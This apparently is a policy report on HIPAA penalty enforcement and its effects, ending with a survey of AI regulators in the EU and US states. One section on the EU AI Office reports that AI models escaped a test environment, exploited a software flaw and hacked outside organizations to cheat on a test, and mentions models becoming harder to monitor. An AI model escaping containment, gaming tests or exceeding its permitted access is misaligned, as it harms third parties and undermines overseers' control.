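In 2024, the Supreme Court's decision in *SEC v. Jarkesy* raised the more basic question of whether agencies can impose fines through their own judges. The Seventh Amendment to the US Constitution preserves the right to a jury in "Suits at common law", the kind of case that English and early American courts of law would have heard. The Court held that the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) could not fine people for securities fraud in its own hearings, which have no jury.

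The Congressional Research Service's *Two Years After SEC v. Jarkesy* (2026) explains the Supreme Court's reasoning. Because a fine is meant to punish, a case seeking one normally requires a jury. The exception is for "public rights", matters such as taxes, immigration and public benefits that Congress may leave to agencies. The Court held that the exception did not apply to securities fraud because it closely resembles ordinary fraud, which courts have heard for centuries. But the Court left in place its 1977 decision in *Atlas Roofing*, which lets an agency fine employers under workplace safety rules without a jury. It compared those rules to a detailed building code with no counterpart in the common law.

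Justice Sotomayor warned in dissent that the decision could threaten more than 200 statutes. Mid-Atlantic Health Law TOPICS, a law firm's newsletter, listed OCR's HIPAA fines among the penalties at risk.

In June 2026 the Supreme Court explained one way for an agency to avoid the problem. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) had fined AT&T about $57 million and Verizon about $47 million for failing to protect customers' location data. In *FCC v. AT&T, Inc.* (2026), eight of the nine justices upheld the FCC's procedure for issuing fines because its orders do not oblige anyone to pay. The FCC can't seize a company's assets, and unpaid fines don't accrue interest. If a company refuses to pay, the government has to prove its whole case again to a jury. The SEC, by contrast, could collect its fines by taking part of a person's wages.

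HIPAA fines work more like the SEC's. Under the federal regulation *Collection of penalty* (eCFR), HHS can deduct a final fine from any money that the federal government or a state agency owes the organization, which for a hospital could include Medicare payments. If HHS sues to collect, the organization can't raise arguments that it made, or could have made, at the agency's hearing. HIPAA fines don't follow the FCC's model, although the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. AT&T* (2026) lists HHS among the agencies with procedures like the FCC's.

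OCR's power to impose fines without a jury therefore seems to depend on the public rights exception. Appeals courts have disagreed about how far the exception reaches, as these six decisions show.

| Case | Appeals court | Who imposed the fine, and for what | Could the agency decide the case? |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Axalta* | Third Circuit | Federal Aviation Administration, hazardous goods on aircraft | Yes |
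| *Sun Valley* | Third Circuit | Department of Labor, a farm's treatment of foreign workers | No |
| *Sligo Creek* | Fourth Circuit | HHS, infection control in a nursing home | Yes |
| *Ortega* | Fifth Circuit | Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, conduct of bank officers | Yes |
| *Bonan* | Seventh Circuit | Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, conduct of a bank's board member | Yes |
| *Texas Tobacco Barn* | Fifth Circuit | HHS, sale of unauthorized vapes | No |

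The disagreement is clearest in the two HHS cases. In *Sligo Creek Center v. United States Department of Health & Human Services* (Heytens, 2026), the court upheld a fine on a Maryland nursing home. More than two dozen residents had tested positive for latent tuberculosis, and the home had not evaluated them for treatment as its own policy required. The home argued that the case resembled an ordinary negligence suit. The court disagreed because the home had taken on these duties by choosing to join Medicare, and because HHS could fine it even if nobody was hurt, whereas a negligence suit requires an actual injury.

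In *Texas Tobacco Barn*, the Fifth Circuit compared the sale of unauthorized vapes to old lawsuits over bad food and wine. It also asked HHS for evidence that such matters had historically belonged only to Congress and the executive branch, and found that HHS had none. That test is much harder for an agency to pass, especially when it enforces a law as recent as HIPAA.

*Sligo Creek* seems the closer match for most HIPAA fines. The same appeals board hears both kinds of case, the same statute governs appeals to the courts, and OCR can also impose a fine when nobody has been harmed. A missing risk analysis has no obvious equivalent in the common law. But HIPAA also covers providers that have nothing to do with Medicare, so HHS could not always argue that they accepted the rules in return for public money. An organization fined for revealing a patient's secrets could also argue that its case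 resembles an old claim for breach of confidence.

The Supreme Court may settle part of this in *Sun Valley*. The justices seemed divided at the argument on November 10, 2026, according to NPR's *Supreme Court seems split over federal agencies' ability to fine* (2026). The Congressional Research Service expects that some questions may stay open even after the Court rules.

If OCR lost the power to decide fines within HHS, few cases would change directly. Thirteen of the 22 penalties in 2024 were settlements, and only Gums Dental's fine went through a full hearing. The indirect effect could be larger, because organizations settle to avoid a fine. OCR would have to rely on Justice Department lawyers to take cases to court, and they might decline some. An organization that knew this could hold out for a smaller payment, though it would need to weigh the cost of a federal trial.

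### The expected penalty

The economist Gary Becker argued in a 1968 paper, *Crime and Punishment*, that people weigh the gain from breaking a law against the chance of punishment and its severity. Applied to a company, and with an allowance for delay, the idea gives a simple rule. The company complies if

C < p × F ÷ (1 + r)^t

where C is the cost of complying, p is the chance of a penalty, F is its size, r is the yearly discount rate and t is the number of years before the company pays. The product p × F is the expected penalty. By this rule, a 1 percent chance of losing $1 million deters as much as a 10 percent chance of losing $100,000.

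In 2024, OCR closed 785 compliance reviews that began with a breach report, and 12 of them ended in penalties totaling $7,813,831. (These figures exclude Heritage Valley, whose review OCR opened after media reports.) For an organization that had already reported a breach, the chance of a penalty was therefore 1.5 percent and the average penalty was about $651,000, so the expected penalty was $9,954.

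The usual five-year delay reduces the expected penalty to about $7,800 at a discount rate of 5 percent and about $6,200 at 10 percent. The estimate also depends heavily on the Solara case. Without its $3 million, the expected penalty would be about $6,100 before discounting.

Some of the 785 organizations had not broken any rules, so the expected penalty for a violator was somewhat higher. The money from all 13 penalized compliance reviews, divided by the 670 reviews that led to corrective action, comes to about $13,100 per review.

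Most organizations that neglect their security never report a large breach, so the penalty they can expect when deciding whether to comply is much smaller than the estimated $10,000 per breach. In 2024, OCR collected $9,023,831 from the 14 organizations with risk analysis failures. If about 1,534,000 organizations were breaking that rule, as the audits suggest, the expected penalty was about $6 a year for each of them. It rises to $29 if only the estimated 316,000 that had made no serious attempt are counted. Some organizations would face much more than these averages. At $10,000 per breach, a hospital network that expected a large breach once every ten years would face about $1,000 a year.

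Compliance costs far more than the expected penalty of $6. HHS estimated that the stronger Security Rule it proposed in December 2024 would cost about $9 billion in the first year and $6 billion in each of the next four. The lower amount works out to about $3,300 a year for each of the 1.8 million organizations that HIPAA covers. This is only a rough guide to the cost of the present rules, because it measures the cost of new duties, includes costs to employers that sponsor health plans, and averages dentists with national insurers. But even a tenth of it, $330, would be more than 50 times the expected penalty.

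For penalties alone to justify spending $3,300 a year, a violator's yearly chance of being penalized would have had to be about 1 in 200. At the actual chance of 1 in 110,000, the average penalty would have had to be about $360 million, far above any HIPAA penalty so far.

The formula leaves out several consequences of being caught. An organization may pay lawyers for years, even if OCR never penalizes it. Most settlements also require a monitored corrective action plan, which costs money to carry out. OCR publicizes its penalties, which can damage an organization's reputation, and patients may sue.

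Most OCR breach investigations also end in corrective action, so an investigated organization that broke the rules has usually delayed the cost of complying rather than avoided it.

The calculation also does not account for fault. An organization that ignores OCR's letters, as Gums Dental did, is much more likely to face a penalty than the average violator.

Finally, Becker's model assumes that people know the law and choose whether to follow it, but many organizations in the pilot audits did not know what HIPAA required. Larger fines would influence these organizations only if publicity about the fines taught them the rule.

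## What made organizations comply when fines were rare?

Direct contact with OCR is the explanation with the best evidence. Most organizations that OCR investigated in 2024 had to change something, but very few paid a penalty. Federal payments persuaded hospitals to buy electronic record systems but seem to have improved security only briefly. Patients' lawsuits can cost far more than OCR's penalties, but it is unclear whether they make hospitals more careful. OCR counts on HIPAA penalties to change how other organizations behave, but there seems to be no study of whether they do.

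### Contact with the regulator

Providers that withheld patients' records often released them long before OCR imposed a penalty, as American Medical Response did. The Diabetes, Endocrinology & Lipidology Center in West Virginia did not respond when a parent asked for a child's records in 2019. It provided them after OCR investigated, and it paid $5,000, according to The Regulatory Review.

Investigations can take a long time to work. *Record Access Remains an Issue* (Fisher, 2026) describes a patient who asked the eye care company Azul Vision for records on January 9, 2023, and complained to OCR on April 27. The company provided the records on January 6, 2025.

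Letters seem to work less well than investigations, judging by the second complaints against Gums Dental and Oregon Health and Science University.

This evidence comes from OCR's own cases and has no comparison group, so some of these providers might have complied anyway. But when a provider ignores a patient for months and then complies soon after an investigator calls, the call is the most likely reason.

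It is less clear whether the improvement lasts, because OCR monitors few organizations afterwards and HHS publishes no figures on repeat violations.

### Forced and voluntary spending on security

Security is harder to study than access to records, because a hospital can neglect it for years before anything goes wrong. *Proactive versus reactive security investments in the healthcare sector* (Kwon and Johnson, 2014) compared hospitals that invested in security before a failure with those that invested after one. The sample covered 2,386 US hospitals over five years (Johnson, 2013, *How Far Does Prevention Go When Securing Health Care Data?*), from 2005 to 2009 (Temple University, *Week 13 Reading Summary*).

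Kwon and Johnson used a Cox proportional hazard model, which estimates how much each factor raises or lowers the rate of security failures. A hazard ratio of 0.9 means the rate is 10 percent lower, and a ratio of 1 means no difference. The table gives their results when they measured investment by its estimated cost, using 3,982 observations.

| Factor | Hazard ratio | Statistically significant? |
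|---|---|---|
| Proactive investment, per unit | 0.960 | Yes |
| Reactive investment, per unit | 0.998 | No |
| Legal pressure | 0.212 | Yes |
| Extra effect of proactive investment under legal pressure | 1.032 | Yes |
| Extra effect of reactive investment under legal pressure | 1.016 | No |

Kwon and Johnson conclude that voluntary investment works better than forced investment. Each unit of proactive investment was associated with a 4 percent lower failure rate when there was no legal pressure, but only about a 1 percent lower rate when there was (0.960 × 1.032 = 0.991).

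The third row complicates that conclusion, because legal pressure itself was associated with a 79 percent lower failure rate among hospitals with no measured security spending. The advantage shrank as spending rose. The law may have made hospitals adopt basic protections, leaving fewer failures for further spending to prevent. If so, the results support a legal minimum as well as voluntary effort.

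Hospitals that invest early may also be better run in general. Kwon and Johnson corrected for this self-selection, but a statistical correction can't completely rule it out. Their data also end in 2009, before most of the HITECH Act's changes took effect.

Other research suggests why forced security spending can achieve less than expected. Angst, Block and colleagues (2017) argue that some hospitals adopt security practices only symbolically while others put them into real use, and that this affects how much they benefit. They found that hospitals with more security systems did not have fewer breaches, according to Security Magazine's *Greater Hospital IT Security Doesn't Mean Fewer Cyberattacks* (2018). That result may understate the systems' effect, since hospitals that expect more attacks have reason to buy more systems.

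*Health-Care Security Strategies for Data Protection and Regulatory Compliance* (Kwon and Johnson, 2013), a study of 243 hospitals, found that compliance did not affect actual security at hospitals with mature security operations. The study measured compliance as the hospitals perceived it, which is a weakness because many organizations in OCR's audits misunderstood what the law required. In separate work, Kwon and Johnson found that prevention and auditing policies had a more significant effect together than either had alone, so safeguards may work better when someone checks them.

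### Paying hospitals to comply

The HITECH Act of 2009 also paid hospitals and doctors to adopt electronic records. The payments worked well for that purpose. Researchers from Harvard and the University of Michigan compared 4,268 eligible hospitals with 851 ineligible ones, using data from 2008 to 2015, and found that adoption rates were 8 percent a year higher at the eligible hospitals (Relias Media, *HITECH Incentives Made a Difference in Hospital EHR Adoption*, 2017).

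The two groups of hospitals may have differed in other ways, but a federal survey of physicians also suggests that money influenced adoption. Healthcare Dive reports that 62 percent of physicians who adopted electronic records after the act did so because of financial incentives or penalties, compared with 23 percent of earlier adopters.

The government tied the payments to "meaningful use" of the new systems, and security was one of the conditions. Doctors had to attest that they had done or reviewed a HIPAA risk analysis and corrected the deficiencies it identified. There were no exemptions, but doctors only had to answer yes or no on the form, according to *Protect Electronic Health Information* by the software company SOAPware.

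Kwon and Johnson (2018), in *Meaningful Healthcare Security*, tested whether hospitals that attested to the first stage of these standards had fewer breaches. They matched the attesting hospitals with similar ones that had not attested and compared how their breaches changed. The attesting hospitals had fewer breaches by outsiders at first but did not keep improving the following year. Accidental breaches by staff rose in the short term, perhaps because employees were still learning the new systems, and fell in the long term. Kwon and Johnson found no link between attestation and malicious breaches by insiders.

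In OCR's 2016 and 2017 audits, 86 percent of organizations fell short on risk analysis, which suggests that many doctors and hospitals had wrongly answered yes. The payments therefore seem to have been more effective at getting organizations to adopt record systems than to secure them. This is only an inference, because the audit results don't show which organizations had received payments.

### When contractors became liable

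Contractors' move from contractual to direct liability in September 2013 created a rough test of whether the law adds anything to a contract.

Yaraghi and Gopal (2018), in *Profiles in patient privacy protection*, studied the 1,819 large breaches that OCR listed between October 2009 and January 2017. Of these, 279 occurred at contractors. They compared contractors with providers, health plans and clearinghouses, which HIPAA already covered.

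| Large breaches per month | Before the 2013 deadline | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contractors | 3.57 | 2.84 | -0.73 |
| Providers, plans and clearinghouses | 13.27 | 22.57 | +9.30 |

Yaraghi and Gopal estimate that the rules prevented 165 breaches at contractors. They projected forward the pre-deadline gap between contractors and a comparison group of providers and plans, and found that the actual gap grew much wider. But breaches rose sharply among providers and plans, which would widen the gap even if contractors had not improved. The drop among contractors was small and not statistically significant.

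Estimates based on the contractors' own record are lower. They avoided about 30 breaches in the 40 months after the deadline if their rate would otherwise have stayed at 3.57 breaches a month, or about 90 if the slight upward trend from before the deadline would have continued.

The change in that trend is better evidence than the estimate of 165. After the rules came in, the monthly number of contractor breaches began to fall by 0.12 to 0.15 each month, depending on which date counts as the start.

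The comparison group may also have been unreliable, because HHS issued its final definition of a breach on the same day as the new liability rules, which may have changed what providers and plans reported. The rules gave contractors new duties as well as exposing them to fines, so the study can't separate the effect of fear of penalties from that of clearer instructions. Direct liability probably improved on contracts alone, but by less than the headline estimate.

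### Publicity after a breach

An organization can't legally keep a large breach secret. It must notify everyone affected within 60 days of discovering the breach, and also prominent news media if more than 500 residents of a state are involved, according to the HHS Office for Civil Rights (OCR) *Annual Report to Congress on Breaches of Unsecured Protected Health Information* for 2024. OCR also publishes a list of large breaches.

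Patients seem to react slowly. In a matched sample of 761 hospitals, Kwon (2015) found that breaches did not affect patients' choices in the short term, but that their cumulative effect over three years significantly reduced outpatient visits. In *Regulation of data breach publication*, a study of market reactions, Bohn and Schiereck (2022) report that investors react to the specific circumstances of a breach. But many hospitals are public or nonprofit and have no shareholders.

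Hospitals respond to bad publicity, though not always by improving security. *Understanding the Relationship Between Data Breaches and Hospital Advertising Expenditures* (2018) compared matched hospitals and linked a breach to a 64 percent increase in yearly advertising spending. Some hospitals also tighten security after a breach, but according to research described by HIPAA Journal, the new measures may get in clinicians' way and harm patients.

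These studies show that publicity can be expensive, which gives hospitals a reason to avoid breaches, but none measured whether publicity reduced later violations.

### One ransomware attack, two settlements

The 2023 attack on Lehigh Valley Health Network led to both a class action and an OCR settlement, so the two can be compared. That February, the network detected malware in the computer system of a physician group it had acquired, according to Fisher. teiss' *Lehigh Valley Health Network to pay $65 million in landmark ransomware settlement* reports that the attackers gained access to information on about 134,000 patients and staff.

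| | Class action | OCR |
|---|---|---|
| Year of settlement | 2024 | 2026 |
| Amount | $65 million | $800,000 |
| Amount per person affected (calculated) | about $485 | about $6 |

The class settlement was 81 times as large as OCR's and came about two years earlier. It equals roughly two fifths of the total dollar value of the penalties OCR has announced since 2003.

This was an extreme case, because few breaches expose anything as sensitive as patients' clinical photographs. It shows how expensive a lawsuit can be, but it is weak evidence of what a typical breach costs.

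The two cases also put pressure on different decisions. Besides the missing risk analysis and the late notices, OCR faulted the network for not regularly reviewing activity in its systems. The patients, who can't sue under HIPAA, alleged that the network's security was inadequate and that the network had disregarded them by not paying the ransom before the photographs appeared online. A hospital that took the ransom argument seriously might spend money on paying attackers instead of keeping them out.

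No study seems to have examined whether hospitals improve their security after such a lawsuit, or whether other hospitals learn from it. Lawsuits usually begin only after a breach becomes known, so they put little pressure on an organization that doesn't expect a breach.

Unlike OCR, state attorneys general can ask a court to order an organization to stop violating the rules, and they can seek damages for residents, according to HHS. But individual settlements, such as the one 33 states reached with Inmediata, don't show how often states act or whether the possibility of state action changes how organizations behave.

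Insurers and business partners could demand better security before anything goes wrong. Apparently no research has tested whether insurers do this effectively in health care, and the evidence on how providers buy technology is discouraging. Marti (2024) matched data on breaches with data on the technology providers use and found that providers relied on purchasing groups, which negotiate contracts for many hospitals at once, or copied the leading providers in their area. They responded little when a product's weaknesses became known, even though vulnerable products led to more breaches. Using the same vendor as other large providers also increased the risk.

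### Did focused enforcement improve access to records?

OCR's Right of Access Initiative comes closest to testing focused enforcement, because it concentrated on one duty that outsiders can measure. OCR reached the first settlement, for $85,000, with a Florida hospital in September 2019, according to Healthcare IT News' *Patients still facing big obstacles getting their own health data*. It resolved 41 cases in the first three years, with settlements totaling about $2.4 million, according to BakerHostetler's *2022 DSIR Report Deeper Dive* (2022). It resolved only 14 more by August 2026, for a total of 55.

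In 2017, before the campaign began, Lye, Forman and colleagues measured access to records by telephoning 83 top-ranked hospitals while posing as patients. *Assessment of US Hospital Compliance With Regulations for Patients' Requests* (2018) reports that all 83 said they could release a full record, but only 44 offered that option on their request forms. Forty-eight quoted fees above the federally recommended $6.50 for electronic records, and one would have charged $541.50 for 200 pages.

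A later series of studies used real requests. For *Health Care Provider Compliance with the HIPAA Right of Individual Access*, McGraw, Fitter and Taylor requested records for users of Ciitizen, a company that helps patients collect them, and scored 210 providers between February and September 2019. Ninety-five broke the rule, and another 13 complied only after at least two calls to supervisors or privacy officers. Together, these two groups made up 51 percent of the providers.

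In the next round, in 2020, that share had fallen to 27 percent of 820 providers, according to HealthITSecurity's *Ciitizen*. The share with at least four of five stars rose from 40 to 67 percent. (HealthITSecurity describes the 67 percent as having exactly four stars, but this can't be right, because another 28 percent had five and 27 percent had one or two.)

The fall from 51 to 27 percent is too large to be chance, but OCR's campaign probably explains little of it. OCR had announced only two of its 55 penalties by then, each for $85,000. Ciitizen also credited the companies that process record requests for providers, as well as new federal rules on data access. McGraw told the magazine For The Record (2020) that "what gets measured and publicly reported tends to get improved", so Ciitizen's own published scores may have helped too.

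The sample also grew, from 51 providers in the first round to 210 and then 820, which may account for part of the improvement, according to The HIPAA Journal's *Ciitizen HIPAA Right of Access Study Shows Significant Improvement in Compliance*. None of the samples was random, and Ciitizen itself worried that providers had learned to treat its users better than other patients.

The improvement also doesn't match what OCR was penalizing, since its access cases mostly concern records that arrived very late or not at all. In 2019, 39 percent of the 210 providers refused to send records in the format the patient had asked for, and 8 percent missed the 30-day deadline. In the 2020 results, 65 percent of the noncompliant providers failed on format and 46 percent on the deadline. At most 27 percent of all providers were noncompliant, so at most 18 percent of all providers failed on format and at most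 12 percent on the deadline. Format failures therefore fell by more than half, while lateness may not have fallen at all.

Ciitizen's scores don't cover the years when OCR imposed most of its access penalties, and other evidence from those years is indirect. According to JD Supra, access was still the second most common issue in the complaints OCR resolved in 2021. Barnes & Thornburg notes that a Concentra patient had to make six requests before getting his records.

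Many patients can now get at least part of their records without going through the request process. The share of people who looked at their records online rose from 25 percent in 2014 to 65 percent in 2024, according to *Individuals' Access and Use of Patient Portals and Smartphone Health Apps*, from the federal health technology office ONC. Even if a new survey found better access today, it would be hard to separate OCR's contribution from the spread of this technology.

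OCR's newer campaign on risk analysis is even harder to assess. It reached its 14th case in June 2026, according to HHS, but there are no recent audit results to show whether more organizations now do the analysis.

### Why large breaches kept rising

The annual number of large breaches more than tripled while OCR was enforcing the law. Yaraghi and Gopal's monthly averages work out to about 200 a year before the 2013 deadline and about 305 a year from then until January 2017. According to The HIPAA Journal, the number rose 61 percent to 656 in 2020 and was 663 in 2024.

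These numbers depend on how many attackers there are and how capable they have become, as well as on compliance, so they are not strong evidence against enforcement. The HHS Office for Civil Rights reports that hacking and similar incidents made up 81 percent of large breaches in 2024. Large breaches involving ransomware had risen by 264 percent since 2018, according to Nixon Peabody's *OCR emphasizes HIPAA security compliance* (2024).

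Breaches not caused by hacking may have declined. They made up the remaining 19 percent in 2024, or about 126 breaches, compared with about 200 breaches of all kinds each year before the 2013 deadline. That is a decline unless hackers caused nearly two fifths of those earlier breaches, and they probably caused far fewer, because many early cases involved lost or stolen devices. Better encryption could explain a decline, but so could the move from laptops and paper to central servers.

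The number of people affected is an even worse measure of compliance. A single attack accounted for about 192 million of the 243 million people affected in 2024.

OCR's two rounds of audits measured compliance more directly. They suggest that it was poor throughout, with no clear sign that it got worse.

Attackers grew stronger, but the organizations they breached were still responsible for their own weak security. OCR's investigators kept finding default passwords, remote access protected by only a password, and accounts with more privileges than they needed. Paubox, an email security company, quotes OCR as telling Congress that "many data breaches could have been prevented through proactive compliance".

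OCR is probably right about basic failures like default passwords. Its case is weaker for inadequate risk analysis, because most organizations have that problem whether or not anyone has attacked them. Investigators would therefore find it at most breached organizations even if it had played no part in the breach. A better test would compare breached organizations with similar ones that had no breach.

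### How good is the evidence for each influence?

The table rates each influence by how well the evidence shows that it changed behavior. "Untested" means the effect could still be large.

| Influence | Rating | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Investigation by OCR | Well supported for the problem investigated | Organizations often comply before any penalty, but nobody has measured how long it lasts |
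| Federal payments | Well supported for adopting record systems, weak for security | Breaches by outsiders fell only briefly |
| Legal duties and liability | Plausible | Contractor breaches turned downward after 2013, and hospitals under legal pressure had fewer failures |
| Publicity | Plausible | Repeated breaches cost hospitals patients, but the effect on security is unknown |
| Patient lawsuits | Plausible | The cost can be very large, but the effect on security is unknown |
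| State attorneys general | Untested | The evidence consists of individual settlements |
| Insurers and contracts | Untested for insurers, doubtful for purchasing | Providers rarely chose technology for its security |
| Penalties against other organizations | Untested | The only before-and-after figures on access predate nearly all of the penalties |

OCR investigations have the best evidence of influencing compliance, but they reached very few organizations. OCR closed 2,167 investigations in 2024, about one for every 840 organizations that HIPAA covers.

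## Who enforces AI laws now, and with what powers and staff?

OCR changed organizations' behavior mainly by investigating them, so an AI regulator's power to investigate matters as well as its power to fine. As of December 2026, the European Commission's AI Office has the strongest investigative powers in Europe or the United States, and it has used them to question more than 30 companies. No US federal agency has similar powers over AI developers. California and Texas have AI laws in force, and laws in New York and Colorado take effect on January 1, 2027.

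None of these regulators seems to publish a separate budget for enforcing its AI law, so the table has no column for money.

| Regulator | Who must comply | What it can demand | Maximum fine | Staff | Actions by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Office | Providers of general-purpose AI models, and of some AI systems | Information, access to models, changes, withdrawal from the market | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover; €35 million or 7% for banned practices | 71 in its two enforcement units | Information requests to more than 30 companies |
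| National authorities in the EU | Providers and users of most other AI systems | Information, documents, changes | Same as above | No total published | No EU-wide count published |
| California attorney general | Developers of the largest models with revenue above $500 million | Safety plans and reports listed in the law | $1 million per violation | No figure published | None known |
| New York's new office and attorney general | Almost the same developers as in California | Safety plans, incident reports, and whatever the office adds by regulation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | No figure published | None, law not yet in effect |
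| Texas attorney general | Anyone who develops or deploys AI in the state | Written information about a system, after a complaint | $200,000 per violation, or $40,000 a day if it continues | No figure published | None known |
| Colorado attorney general | Companies that build or use automated tools for important decisions about people | Compliance records | $20,000 per violation | No figure published | None, law not yet in effect |

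### The European Commission's AI Office

The EU's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI systems based on what people use them for, and has separate rules for general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which other companies build into their products. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules on models.

Every provider of such a model must document it, have a copyright policy and publish a summary of the content used to train it. Providers of the most advanced models must also assess and reduce "systemic" risks, such as large cyberattacks, help with biological weapons or loss of human control. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The thresholds in California and New York are ten times higher, at 10^26.

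These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. It can now request documents, test models, order a company to reduce a risk, and fine it up to €15 million or 3 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). It can also interview a company's staff (Fortune, 2026), and the Act lets it restrict a model or withdraw it from the EU market. If a company ignores a request for information, the Commission can send a second one and then fine the company for not answering, according to Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*.

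The office also supervises some finished products, namely AI systems whose provider made the underlying model and systems built into very large online platforms and search engines. For these products, it enforces the Act's bans, such as the one on AI that manipulates people in harmful ways, and the duty to tell users they are talking to a machine.

Politis' *EU Begins Enforcing New AI Act Rules as Commission Expands Staffing* counts 71 people in the two AI Office units that enforce the AI Act, one responsible for regulation and compliance and the other for the safety of advanced models. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, puts the safety unit alone at 36. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, told the European Parliament that the safety unit had more than 40 people, out of more than 140 in the whole office (Pisonero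 Hernández, in *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). That leaves about 30 to 35 people in the compliance unit, and roughly half of the office working on something other than enforcement.

The European Commission expects to fill about 40 more posts in these two units during 2027. The posts depend on the 2027 budget and come with one-year contracts that can be extended to a total of six years, according to its *Job opportunities within the AI Office* (2026). Fortune reported in July that the office was adding 38 people. These are probably the same posts. If so, few or none of the new staff had started by December 2026.

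The office has struggled to hire before. Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* reported a staff of more than 125 and a plan to recruit another 35 by the end of that year, which would have made at least 160. Virkkunen's later figure of "more than 140" suggests that the office fell short, although both counts are only lower limits. The advocacy group Pour Demain wants at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models alone by 2030, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*

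### The first requests under the AI Act

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, 2026, three weeks after it gained its powers. The requests went to more than 30 companies in the United States, Europe and Asia (Borak, 2026, *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*). Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model providers, describes the office as very cooperative before the requests in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

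Virkkunen told Euractiv that the Commission had written to developers that had not published the summary of their training data or had not answered its informal questions. The Commission left out some providers because it had already been in close contact with them. Most of the companies it wrote to had to explain how they follow the copyright rules. Some developers of the most advanced models also had to describe how they protect a model from theft by people or by AI, how much access they give outside evaluators and how they monitor customers' use of a released model.

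Two incidents in July made the safety questions more urgent. Two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment, used an unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet, and hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models and datasets. Stan reports that they did so to cheat on the test. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had hacked three outside organizations during testing. Foo reports in *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* that Commission officials were talking to both companies by July 31.

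In October Virkkunen confirmed that OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese companies had received binding requests (Inside IT, *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken*, 2026). OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It also asked about reports that new models are becoming harder to monitor, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026).

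By early December, the Commission had not announced any findings of violations or any fines. Four months is too short a time to judge the Commission, since the cases OCR penalized in 2024 had taken a median of more than five years.

The inquiry may also fail if the Act doesn't cover models that escape during testing, a question raised in Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026). The Act exempts research, testing and development done before a company puts a model on the market, and lawyers quoted by Constantin think this puts the incidents outside the Commission's jurisdiction.

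That argument is strongest if the company had not yet released the model. If the model was already on sale, its provider had a continuing duty to assess and reduce its risks, and the escape is evidence of how well the provider did so. The Act doesn't exempt "testing in real world conditions", but that phrase describes planned trials outside the laboratory and fits an accidental escape poorly. If the exemption applies, the AI Office would have little power over a developer's most dangerous experiments until the model reached customers.

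### National authorities and postponed duties

National authorities enforce the AI Act for most other AI systems, and the European Data Protection Supervisor enforces it for systems used by EU institutions. The Supervisor can fine those institutions up to €750,000 for breaking the transparency rules (European Commission's *Safer and more transparent AI*, 2026).

The Act required the 27 member states to name their authorities by August 2, 2025. A year later, the European Commission still warned in *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) that enforcement would depend on member states ensuring that these authorities were "properly designated and adequately resourced". The wording suggests that some countries were late or had given their authorities too little money, but the Commission didn't name any. It also hasn't published a total for the authorities'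 staff.

The authorities also have less to enforce than the EU first planned. The largest part of their work will be overseeing "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education, credit and policing. The rules for these systems were due to apply from August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus, which entered into force on July 27, 2026 (National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). The rules will now apply to standalone high-risk systems from December 2, 2027, and to those built into regulated products, such as machinery, from August 2, 2028. The same amendment expanded the AI Office's enforcement role (Orrick's *EU AI Act Update*, 2026).

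For now, national authorities enforce the bans and the transparency rules, both of which expanded on December 2, 2026. The requirement to mark AI-generated content now also applies to companies whose AI systems were on the market before August. A new ban covers systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent, according to AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

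### California and New York

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and puts its main duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a report with each new model and a safety framework that explains how they test for and limit catastrophic risks. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage in a single incident.

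The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million per violation. Violations include failing to publish the framework, report a serious incident or follow the company's own framework. The rule that companies must follow their own frameworks lets the attorney general act without first writing technical standards, but it also lets each company choose the standard it will be held to, so a company can limit its liability under that rule by promising little.

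SB 53 gives the state no right to inspect or test a model. Developers send incident reports to the California Office of Emergency Services, which can't fine anyone. The state's enforcement lawyers work in a different agency.

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally stricter than California's law. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on the condition that the legislature amend it, and she signed the amendments on March 27, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* finds that the two states now require identical safety frameworks and model reports and define catastrophic risk the same way. New York also uses the $500 million revenue threshold, as PYMNTS's *New York Joins California in Setting AI Regulation Benchmarks* (2026) reported.

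New York differs mainly in creating a specialist regulator. A new office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers, will receive incident reports and can write regulations (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026). That could matter more than the wording of the law, because the office can add detail as the technology changes without new legislation. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) calls the office's rulemaking and enforcement authority broad.

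The office will enforce some of the duties and the attorney general will enforce others, according to Davis Polk. The maximum fine is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Braidwood (2026), who heads an AI compliance company. The office opens in less than a month, and the state has published no staffing figure for it.

### Texas and Colorado

The Texas and Colorado laws apply to ordinary businesses, not only to the largest developers. This makes them closer to HIPAA, because a single office has to watch a very large number of organizations.

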